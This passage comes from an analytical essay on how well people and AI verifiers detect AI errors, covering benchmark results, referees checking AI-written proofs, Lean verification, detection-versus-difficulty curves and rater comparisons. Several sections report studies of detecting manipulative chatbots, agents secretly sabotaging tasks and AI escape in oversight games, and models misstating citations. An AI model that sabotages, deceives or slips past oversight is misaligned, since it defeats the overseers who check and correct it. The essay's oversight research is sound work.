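| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| BIG-Bench: reasoning puzzles | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert-level questions | 12.5% | 19.3% |
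| Hidden Agenda: is a chatbot manipulating its user? | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies: is a chatbot misleading its user? | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena: is an AI agent secretly sabotaging a task? | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| All except SimpleQA Verified | 49.9% | 68.9% |

The AI was wrong on 31% of items. Most people answered correctly on roughly three in ten of those, or 8.9% of all items. On items the AI got right, people were correct about 60% of the time. People and the AI therefore tend to fail on the same questions, so a rater's overall accuracy overstates how well that rater can correct the AI.

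The three-in-ten figure estimates how often people would have known a better answer, not how often they would have caught the error, because they hadn't seen the AI's answers. Their detection rate could be higher, since an answer can look wrong to someone who doesn't know the right one, or lower, since people who see the AI's answer may give up a correct one of their own. Participants could use the web and AI tools, as long as they didn't rely only on AI. This may have made their mistakes more like the model's.

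The non-experts' score of 44.3% on GPQA Diamond needs extra caution, because Xu and colleagues always displayed the correct answer as the first option and the figure is a majority vote by people who could consult an AI. The score looks surprisingly high for this subset, which consists of 198 GPQA questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

The three sets about chatbots and agents come closer to measuring error-spotting, because people read a transcript and judged whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. On SHADE-Arena, people did worse than chance. They recognized behaviour that resembled everyday fraud but missed sabotage hidden in routine work, such as a wrong amount in an allocation. On Hidden Agenda, they slightly outperformed the AI. They noticed attempts to coax personal information out of someone, while the AI was better at detecting suspicious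 links. Another model had written most of each innocent Hidden Agenda transcript, so a difference in style may have helped. Accuracy on these sets still combines misses with false alarms, and about two-thirds of the transcripts were deceptive.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether people do better when they see the model's suggestions. They chose items where the model had reported low confidence and showed a new group the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Jain and colleagues had found in work on fact-checking that simply showing people a model's output often doesn't help.

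| | People alone | People shown two suggestions | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's answer was right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 (5.8 to 29.0) |
| AI's answer was wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 (−2.2 to 12.7) |

Most of the benefit came from people accepting good suggestions. When the AI's answer was wrong, the gain was small and could be due to chance, though the interval also includes useful improvements of up to about 13 points. The two intervals overlap, and the researchers didn't report a direct test of whether the gains differed. People deferring to the AI would be expected to produce this pattern, but one gain being significant and the other not is weaker evidence of deference than it seems.

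Xu and colleagues also report that when the AI's answer was wrong, people adopted one of its two suggestions 61% of the time. Of those responses, 22% were correct, presumably because the AI's second suggestion was right, so about 48% of all responses to these items repeated a wrong suggestion. People who rejected both suggestions were correct only slightly more often, at 29%.

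## Mathematicians checking AI-written proofs

Hiring specialists avoids many of the problems that arise when raters don't know the subject. In research mathematics, though, only a handful of people may be able to judge a proof. If they miss an error, nobody is better placed to determine whether the proof is correct.

### Why one step matters so much

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution first proves that a certain set of numbers can't contain both a number and its negative. It later treats this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second, so everything that relies on the second claim is unproved.

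A false step in a proof doesn't make the theorem false, and a specialist can sometimes repair the step in one line. But longer proofs have more places to go wrong. If a proof has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.

Mathematicians often trust one another instead of checking every step. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians accept proofs, gives the example of Vladimir Voevodsky. Years after publishing an important paper, he discovered that a key lemma in it was wrong. The error survived because mathematicians rarely check a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail.

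Fluent use of a field's vocabulary is a poor reason to trust an AI proof, because a model can write fluently and still make a basic mistake. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid describes errors that no human who knew what all the words meant would make. Models also overstate the published results they cite, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

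In *IMProofBench*, a collection of research-level proof problems, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) also report that a flawed proof often contains just one wrong claim or convenient assumption that makes the problem much easier. The model may introduce it as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes take the same shortcut, so a second model's agreement can be misleading. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at Toronto, told Scientific American that the models "are not very honest". Schmitt and colleagues found no evidence that models knowingly presented flawed arguments, but they often couldn't see the models' reasoning.

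### The first round of First Proof

First Proof tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they haven't yet published, so the systems can't look up the answers. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten such problems and revealed their solutions nine days later. They had also tried the problems on publicly available models, which produced a confident proof of every one, but only two of the proofs were correct.

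OpenAI's unreleased models worked on the ten problems for a week with feedback from mathematicians, and the company posted their answers to all ten. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that he and his colleagues believed six had a high chance of being correct. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that other mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of those six. By March, only five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct. Google DeepMind's Aletheia system had six apparently correct proofs, though experts still disagreed about one of them.

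At least one wrong proof had therefore convinced the people at OpenAI who worked on it. If all five correct proofs were among the six they trusted, they had rightly doubted four of the five wrong ones, a detection rate of 80%. Five wrong proofs are far too few to estimate the rate reliably.

Nobody formally graded this round, and the organizers found some of the answers nearly impossible to check. They hired referees for the next one.

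### Thirty referees and 39 answers

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organizers themselves ran four AI systems on ten new problems. A technical failure left them with 39 answers instead of 40. Thirty specialists met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June 2026, and two or three of them graded each answer without knowing which system had written it. The editors then combined the referees' recommendations into one verdict.

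| Verdict | Meaning | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Essentially flawless | Any complaints are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or correct mathematics with poor citations or writing | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy isn't clearly salvageable | 19 |

The first two verdicts counted as a pass. When referees were unsure whether a mathematical error was minor or major, the editors told them to call it minor if they would trust a competent specialist to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction.

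ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus that has several models check one another's work, produced passing solutions to six problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a system from UCLA produced five each. A system from Princeton, whose run had technical faults, produced one.

Some errors were easy to expose. One rejected answer contained two false inequalities about the sizes of four-dimensional boxes. A referee scaled every box by a factor c, which multiplied the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so neither inequality could hold at every size. At least five of the 19 rejected answers also included a statement that they were incomplete.

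Other errors took knowledge of the literature to catch. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its proof of one theorem on a result it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had contributed the problem. The paper didn't contain that result, which was essentially the theorem itself. All three referees noticed. On a problem about random processes, the same model used a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. The gap between the two was the problem's main difficulty, and the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error.

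Many answers covered routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hard ones, so a referee who checked a few passages at random would mostly find correct mathematics. Poor citations also made the proofs harder to check, because a referee can't easily compare a step with its source if the answer just calls the step "standard". Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that the organizer Lauren Williams was surprised by how badly the systems cited earlier work, even when told to check their references.

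The referees mostly agreed on whether an answer should pass, and the disagreements in the editors' summaries are between neighbouring grades. One referee called ProofCouncil's answer to the first problem essentially flawless, while another asked for minor revisions because some of the wording was hard to understand. On problem 8, the referees debated whether ProofCouncil's answer needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The answer relied on a "fact" that ProofCouncil wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they spent a lot of time considering how to prove it.

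This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of errors the referees caught, because their verdicts were the ground truth. The referees also met in person and could ask one another to clarify the mathematics, so their judgments weren't fully independent. The contributors had already solved the problems, which gave the referees an advantage that referees of new results lack.

Even so, the checking was slow. Thirty people spent two days on 39 answers, or about a day and a half of specialist time per answer, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced all ten of its answers for $117. According to Moskowitz in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, some correct proofs were so strange or clunky that they took a mathematician hours to decipher.

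### Graders who disagree about the reasoning

*IMProofBench* measured agreement between graders more directly. Each question's author normally grades the models' answers, giving 0 to 3 points for progress towards a proof. For 18 questions, Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade the same answers independently, which gave 144 comparisons between pairs of graders.

The two graders gave the same progress score in 56.2% of comparisons and were within one point of each other in 89.6%. In the remaining 10.4%, they differed by at least two points out of three, so one grader might have seen a complete solution where the other saw only minor progress. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40.

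The graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. The second figure is not far above chance, since two graders who each marked a random 30% of answers as containing incorrect logic would agree 58% of the time.

Some of the disagreement came from graders rejecting good work. Schmitt and colleagues found that a second grader sometimes marked a solution wrong because they didn't know that a result the model had cited really existed. The question's author would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the study suggests that even mathematicians can have trouble agreeing on what is wrong with a proof. Checking only the final answer would avoid much of this disagreement, but it is a poor substitute for checking the proof. The correlation between a model's score on questions with a definite final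 answer and its score for the proof was only 0.51.

### Testing automatic checkers on referees' errors

Because First Proof published its referee reports, other researchers can test whether AI models find the same errors. Barkallah and colleagues dropped one system whose proofs were full of errors. From the other three systems, they kept 16 answers on which the referees agreed. Three of these answers were correct and 13 were flawed. They then had GPT-5.5 merge the referees' overlapping complaints into a list of 24 distinct errors, each tied to a passage in the proof.

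An automatic checker has to quote the faulty passage and explain what is wrong with it. In Barkallah and colleagues' method, a model rewrites the proof as short blocks, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and then checks each block separately. In a single run, the method found 66% of the errors the referees had found, compared with 54% when the model read the proof as a whole. About three-quarters of the flags from each method matched an error on the referees' list.

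The difference is small in absolute terms, at roughly 16 errors compared with 13. GPT-5.5 also decided which flags matched which errors, so its mistakes could affect both the list and the scores. Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' list as complete, but some of the unmatched flags may be real errors that the referees missed. That happened with summaries, where people who rechecked old labels often agreed with the models. The list's accuracy matters more if companies use automatic checkers to train models, since a wrong entry could make a good checker look bad.

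### When the experts' answer key is wrong

Answer keys written by experts can also be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used set of very hard questions that specialists wrote to test AI models. In July 2025, an audit by the research organization FutureHouse found that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading. Schmitt and colleagues cite the audit as reporting "substantial noise" in the exam.

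Errors on this scale would seriously distort a measured detection rate. Suppose 29 of 100 answers in a key are wrong, and a model correctly answers half the questions where the key is right and half where it is wrong. Suppose the model's wrong answers never match the key's. Grading against the key would count 64.5 of the model's answers as wrong on average, but 14.5 of those would be right. A perfect rater would accept those 14.5 and appear to have missed 22% of the model's errors.

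Xu and colleagues' comparison of people and AI used questions from this exam, so it may have the same problem. Some of the answers to those questions that were counted as mistakes, by people or by the AI, may have been correct and marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

### Proofs by the hundred

By October 2026, AI systems were solving many more research problems. ProofCouncil answered nine of the ten problems correctly in First Proof's third round, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that the referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof with bad citations no longer got the same grade as one with a small mathematical error.

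The organizers also introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and that an answer counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. A system that reliably declined whenever its answer would be wrong would save referees a lot of work. Correct answers could still be hard to read. First Proof (2026) reports that a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition.

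On 6 October, two days before those referees met, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count another 14 proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

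Those 17 cases are only the errors people found within four days, so they don't give an error rate for the collection. At the June referees' pace, checking all 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days of specialist time, and each specialist could judge only the few in their own field.

Many of the manuscripts came with a computer-checkable proof, which removes much of the work of checking them. Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results had a complete proof of this kind. In November 2026 the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the papers came with code for such a proof.

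### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians had needed this kind of help before. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. Fukui reports that after years of work the referees were "99% certain" it was correct but could not check all the computations. Hales and others rewrote the whole proof so that a computer could check it, finishing in 2014.

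Lean, a proof checker that many mathematicians use, requires the author to write the theorem, its definitions and its proof in a precise formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Its checks aren't affected by fatigue or the author's reputation, and it rejects any step justified only by "standard arguments".

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, wrote a long paper arguing that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer doubted the argument without looking for a specific error, and suggested that he formalize it in Lean. To do so, he had to state separately a claim that his manuscript had passed over. He then realized that he had never proved this claim, although his whole argument depended on it.

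On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had written it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to referee by reading. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers. Some also ran several independently written checkers on it and listed the axioms it used, because a hidden extra assumption could make it worthless. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof on 21 November.

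They also certified the statement, which still needs human judgment. The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone formalizes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample. Lean would accept this disproof, but it wouldn't refute Fermat's theorem, which is about positive integers. Some of the answers that First Proof's referees rejected had a related fault, because they proved something other than what the problem required. A proof checker would catch this only if somebody had first formalized the right statement.

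Checking a statement usually takes far less work than checking a proof, but the amount varies. For the Riemann hypothesis, checkers could compare Alpöge's theorem with a statement already in Lean's library. A theorem in a newer field may depend on dozens of definitions that nobody has formalized, and an error in any of them can change the theorem's meaning. When Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's manuscripts four days after their release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

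## Whether detection declines gradually or collapses as tasks get harder

A company that pays raters needs to know how far it can trust them on tasks slightly harder than those it has tested them on. If detection declines gradually, raters' results on current tasks are a fair guide to how well they will do on the harder ones. If detection collapses at some level of difficulty, raters may perform well right up to that level, so their past results would not predict the collapse.

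### Three possible curves

Let x be the difficulty of a task, measured as the percentage of people in a specified group who would fail it, and let D be the detection rate. These three curves use invented numbers and assume that the rater rejects 10% of correct outputs at every difficulty.

Gradual decline: D = 0.10 + 0.80 / (1 + e^((x − 50)/12))

Sharp threshold: D = 0.90 if x is below 60, and 0.10 otherwise

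Fall below chance: D = 0.90 / (1 + e^((x − 50)/12))

| Difficulty | Gradual: detection | d′ | Threshold: detection | d′ | Below chance: detection | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 87% | 2.42 | 90% | 2.56 | 87% | 2.40 |
| 30 | 77% | 2.03 | 90% | 2.56 | 76% | 1.98 |
| 50 | 50% | 1.28 | 90% | 2.56 | 45% | 1.16 |
| 70 | 23% | 0.53 | 10% | 0 | 14% | 0.21 |
| 90 | 13% | 0.14 | 10% | 0 | 3% | −0.58 |

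The first formula is a logistic curve, which falls slowly, then faster around the middle, then slowly again. It levels off at 10%, which is chance for this rater because they also flag 10% of right outputs. A detection rate of 23% is therefore still above chance.

A rater's ability to catch errors might collapse at a certain level of difficulty, instead of declining gradually, if checking depends on one piece of knowledge, such as the language of the source.

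On the third curve, the rater eventually flags right outputs more often than wrong ones, and d′ becomes negative. This can happen when wrong answers are selected for how convincing they look. Suppose wrong answers look one standard deviation more wrong than right answers on average. If a model writes ten wrong answers to each question and shows only the most convincing one, the answers shown will look about half a standard deviation less wrong than ordinary right answers. A rater judging a mix of these answers and ordinary right ones would do better by reversing every verdict.

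Response bias, c, rises from roughly 0 to between 1.2 and 1.6 under all three curves, even though the rater rejects the same share of correct outputs throughout. It rises because c measures the rater's threshold from the midpoint between the bell curves for correct and wrong outputs, and that midpoint moves when wrong outputs start to look more like correct ones. A higher c on harder tasks therefore doesn't prove that raters have become more trusting, since more trusting raters would also reject fewer correct outputs.

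The detection rate can also stay level while the rater loses the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. If a rater always catches 60% of errors but goes from rejecting 10% of correct outputs to rejecting 60%, their d′ falls from about 1.5 to 0.

### People judging five kinds of task

The most direct human evidence on how difficulty affects error detection comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task, then asked people to judge some of the answers. The models date from 2020 to 2023, so their accuracy is now mostly of historical interest.

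| Task | Measure of difficulty | Example | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, with numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 | 35 |
| Anagrams of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | "ngiotuq" | 50 |
| Locality: the largest city within some distance of another | How little known the named city is | Within 27 km of Toronto | 92 |
| Science: multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's ratings of difficulty | The speed of light in moving glass | 72 |
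| Transforms: rearranging or reformatting information | Length of the text and amount of change | Extracting the domain from an email address | 39 |

The researchers used an initial study of what people found difficult to put these measures on one scale from 0 to 100. The score is the percentage of people that participants expected to fail, which may differ from the percentage who would actually fail. Most participants weren't experts, and some kinds of task score very high. If a question about Toronto scores 92, we can probably learn little about easy tasks from the locality questions.

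In the second study, participants recruited online marked models' answers as correct, incorrect, avoidant (no real answer) or unsure. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all* reports that participants typically accepted 10% to 40% of the wrong answers. The detection rate would then be 60% to 90%, if marking an answer "unsure" counts as catching it.

The researchers looked for a safe region, a range of difficulty in which models rarely err and people notice when they do. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. They found none for locality, science or transforms, even among the questions people considered easiest.

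This result is partly due to the old models. The share of answers that are wrong and accepted is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors people miss. If a model is wrong 30% of the time and people miss 30% of its errors, they accept wrong answers 9% of the time. If the model were wrong only 2% of the time, the same people would accept wrong answers 0.6% of the time. Lexin Zhou and colleagues describe their measure as how often people believed a wrong answer, which seems to combine the two rates. If Engadget's range of 10% to 40% is also a share of all answers, people missed a larger share of the errors than that.

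The exception for anagrams is informative because long anagrams are hard to solve but easy to check. The study's example "elmtweoascnednkg" has a difficulty of 97, yet anyone given the answer "acknowledgements" can cross off the letters in under a minute. To check an answer for the largest city within 98 km of Altea, Spain, a rater has to find the other cities in range and compare their populations, which is most of the original task. Plotting detection against the difficulty of solving will therefore produce quite different curves for different kinds of task, even with the same raters.

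Models made more errors on harder questions, but people didn't reject more answers. This puts a limit on how many errors they could have caught. If a share p of the answers is wrong and F is the false alarm rate, people reject this share of all answers:

p × D + (1 − p) × F

Suppose that on easy questions 20% of answers are wrong, and people catch 90% of the errors and reject 15% of the right answers. They reject 30% of answers overall. If 80% of answers to hard questions are wrong and people still reject only 30%, they catch at most 37.5% of the errors, and fewer if they also reject any right answers. A rejection rate that stays flat while errors become more common therefore suggests that detection fell, unless people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones even on easy questions and so had little ability to lose.

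People knew which questions were hard. They still often accepted wrong answers to those questions when they could have said they weren't sure, according to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the study from Universitat Politècnica de València.

### Models that guess and models that decline

Early models in the study often gave no usable answer. Later ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer instead, and GPT-4 almost never declined to answer. The models also didn't reliably decline more often as questions got harder, so the people reading the answers had to catch the extra errors.

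*How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) suggests having a model estimate its confidence in each answer and reply "I don't know" when that confidence is below a cut-off, such as 80%. A task would then count as safe if the model either answers correctly or replies "I don't know".

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that aren't correct, including refusals and partial answers (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. In September, using an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. So although newer models tended to guess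 more in the 2024 study, they don't always do so.

The difference matters a lot for raters. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and give no partial answers. The model with a rate of 51% gives about 20 wrong answers, while the one with a rate of 4% gives one or two. Raters checking the second model would rarely see an error, which might make them more lenient. Its errors might also be harder to catch if it declines to answer when unsure and errs only when wrongly confident. The benchmark doesn't involve human raters, so it can't confirm either effect.

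### Machine verifiers

Researchers can collect far more judgments from AI models than from people. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models failed it.

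As problems got harder, the verifiers rejected a larger share of correct solutions, while the share of errors they caught stayed roughly level, with no consistent trend. They were therefore getting worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On harder problems, their own solutions were more often wrong, which led them to reject correct solutions. When GPT-4o rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, its own reasoning contained a mistake in 39.1% of cases. A verifier with a wrong solution will also disagree with most other wrong solutions, which probably explains why error detection held up. A non-expert who answers a GPQA question alone and flags every answer that differs from their own would behave in much the same way.

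The participants in Lexin Zhou and colleagues' study seem to have made the opposite error, because they kept accepting answers as questions got harder. Perhaps many of them judged the answers without working out their own. The machine result is not evidence that difficulty has no effect on people's detection rates.

Detection rates weren't flat for every model that Yefan Zhou and colleagues tested. Two models that reason at length before giving a verdict caught more errors on easier problems. Most leading models now reason at length, so these two may represent current verifiers better than the models behind the main result.

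The same study found that some verifiers did worse than guessing on hard reasoning problems with few answer options. Suppose a question has k options and the verifier always settles on a wrong one, picked at random. It then rejects every correct answer and accepts a wrong answer only when it matches its own, so its detection rate is (k − 2)/(k − 1). With three options, it catches 50% of errors and rejects 100% of correct answers. With ten options, it catches 89% of errors, so it is much closer to chance. This can happen even if nobody selects convincing errors. People who share a misconception could in principle also do worse than guessing.

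Detection depended heavily on the strength of the model being checked. In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those made by a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had failed at least once, so easier problems can't explain the difference. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or got basic arithmetic wrong, while stronger models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

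On problems of medium difficulty, a verifier's accuracy at judging solutions rose steadily with its own ability to solve the problems, but on hard problems it barely rose. For example, one verifier solved about 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems and another solved about 40%, yet they judged solutions about equally well. A small gain in ability may therefore have no visible effect on a verifier's judgments.

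### Oversight across a capability gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured difficulty by the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees. The overseers, all AI models, played four games: finding a hidden enemy, judging a debate, spotting sabotaged code, and stopping an AI's escape in a war game.

The researchers rated each model's skill on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer has rating G in a game and its opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

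1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. An overseer rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, one rated 400 points lower wins 9%, and one rated 800 points lower wins 1%. This gradual decline follows from the rating formula, so it isn't independent evidence that oversight fails gradually.

The model assumes that, as general ability increases, a player's skill at each game stays flat until the player can manage the game at all, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once further ability no longer helps. In the debate game, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters gained almost nothing, so the outcome depended on more than the gap in general ability between them. With sabotaged code, stronger models won more often because they produced working sabotage more often. Overseers were no more likely to miss working sabotage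 when a stronger model had written it.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how likely nested oversight is to succeed. In this setup, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other games. These estimates are for whole chains of AI overseers, so they can't be used as detection rates for a human rater.

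### Averages and selection

A group's average detection rate can decline gradually even if each rater's drops sharply. For example, six raters might each catch 90% of errors below a personal difficulty threshold and 10% above it, with thresholds at 20, 40, 45, 55, 60 and 80.

| Difficulty | Raters still below their threshold | Average detection | Gradual curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6 of 6 | 90% | 87% |
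| 30 | 5 of 6 | 77% | 77% |
| 50 | 3 of 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 70 | 1 of 6 | 23% | 23% |
| 90 | 0 of 6 | 10% | 13% |

If each rater's detection collapses at a different level of difficulty, the average across raters can look almost identical to a gradual decline, even though no individual rater declines gradually. A company whose raters have such sharp thresholds could find them and send harder tasks to the people who can still judge them. Reassigning tasks would help less if everyone declined gradually.

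Selection can do the reverse and make detection appear to collapse when raters haven't changed. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 80 easy to catch and 20 hard. Raters catch 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. If a better model avoids most of the easy errors but still makes the hard ones, the overall rate falls even though raters catch the same share of each kind.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Caught | Missed | Detection rate |
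| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 80 | 20 | 76 | 24 | 76% |
| Better model | 10 | 20 | 13 | 17 | 43% |
| Better still | 0 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20% |

The detection rate falls from 76% to 43% and then to 20%, even though each rater catches each kind of error exactly as well as before and the number of missed errors falls slightly. Someone who looked only at the detection rate might conclude that the raters had reached the limit of their ability.

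Researchers can check for this by giving raters the same set of errors each time, or by reporting easy and hard errors separately. A low detection rate matters whatever its cause, because if the raters' verdicts are used as training data, a model that makes only hard errors will receive approval for most of them.

Selection also can't explain everything that changes when models improve, because a new model can add hard errors as well as remove easy ones. The 68% and 17% in *Variation in Verification* come from the same set of problems, so the stronger model made subtler mistakes on problems the weaker one had also failed.

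### Which curve fits best

The evidence best fits a gradual decline in people's average detection, but it is thin. Lexin Zhou and colleagues' account doesn't point to a single difficulty at which people suddenly stop catching errors in all five kinds of task. In Dong and colleagues' study, experts' detection rate also fell steadily as the bad scores got closer to the right ones, although that measures the size of the error, not the difficulty of the task. Both results are averages over several people, so either could hide points at which an individual's detection drops sharply.

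A rater's ability to catch errors seems most likely to drop suddenly where checking depends on something the rater either knows or doesn't. A rater who has never heard of a legal precedent can't recall that a later court overruled it. Detection probably declines more gradually for long proofs and summaries, because the rater can check some parts and not others. Even so, a specialist may be able to check every step of a proof except the one containing the error.

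The evidence that detection falls below chance is patchier. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, while the authors found the most errors there, so confident writing can push people's judgments in the wrong direction. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, people judged fewer than half of the sabotage transcripts correctly, but that doesn't necessarily mean d′ was negative. If about two-thirds of those transcripts were deceptive, someone who accepted them all would have scored about 33%, so leniency alone could explain a score below half.

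To separate the three curves, researchers would have to follow individual raters across a wide range of difficulty. Each rater would judge the same number of right and wrong answers at, say, nine levels, from problems they can nearly always solve to problems they nearly always fail. The researchers could set those levels by having each rater solve similar problems beforehand. (Using the same problems would give the rater an answer to compare with.)

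The wrong answers would come in three sets. The first would contain the same kind of planted error at every difficulty level, such as a missing term in an equation, so that harder problems didn't also have subtler mistakes. The second would contain natural errors from a single model. The third would also contain natural errors, but in answers that a reward model had picked as the most convincing of ten attempts. If detection fell below the false alarm rate only in the third set, the reward model's selection would be the likely cause.

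The researchers would then fit a separate curve to each rater. With a gradual decline like the one above, a rater would catch 66% of errors ten difficulty points below the middle of the curve and 34% ten points above it. With a sharp threshold, those rates would be 90% and 10%. Using 40 wrong answers at each level gives a 95% margin of error of about 15 points around 66%, which is small enough to distinguish the two patterns. Adding 40 right answers per level brings the total to 720 judgments per rater for each set of errors, or 60 hours of work at five minutes per judgment.

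## Comparing systems whose text is nearly as good as human writing

Companies use human judgments to decide which of two models is better. Raters see an output from each model and choose the better one, and the model that wins more often ranks higher. If both models rarely make errors, or raters miss most of them, each model can win about half the comparisons even when one makes errors twice as often as the other.

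### Three questions about a text

Researchers may ask raters whether a machine wrote a text, which of two texts is better, or whether a text contains an error. The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. An accurate article may be full of phrases typical of chatbots. A reader may prefer a fluent translation to a clumsy one without noticing that the fluent one leaves out a fact. People make mistakes too, so an error doesn't show that a machine wrote the text.

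Testing whether raters can tell a model's text from a person's doesn't show whether the model writes as well as the person. Raters may fail to tell the two apart because they haven't noticed additional errors in the model's text, and they may succeed even when the two are equally good.

### How a real difference disappears

Suppose system A makes an error in a share a of its outputs, and system B in a smaller share b. Raters catch a share h of the errors (h is the detection rate), never object to a correct output, and guess when they see no difference. For each pair of outputs, one of three things happens:

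- The rater sees an error only in A's output and picks B. If errors are independent, the probability is ah(1 − bh).
- The rater sees an error only in B's output and picks A, with probability bh(1 − ah).
- The rater sees an error in both or neither, and guesses.

B wins every pair of the first kind and half of the third, so its share of wins is

½ + ½[ah(1 − bh) − bh(1 − ah)] = ½ + h(a − b)/2

Call the excess over one half δ. To detect it, researchers need roughly this many comparisons:

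n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × ¼ / δ² ≈ 1.96/δ²

The first 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of finding a real one. The ¼ is the variance of a single win-or-lose choice. (That the result also comes to 1.96 is a coincidence.)

| A's error rate | B's error rate | Detection rate | B's share of wins | Comparisons needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
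| 40% | 20% | 80% | 58% | 306 |
| 10% | 5% | 80% | 52% | 4,900 |
| 10% | 5% | 30% | 50.75% | about 35,000 |

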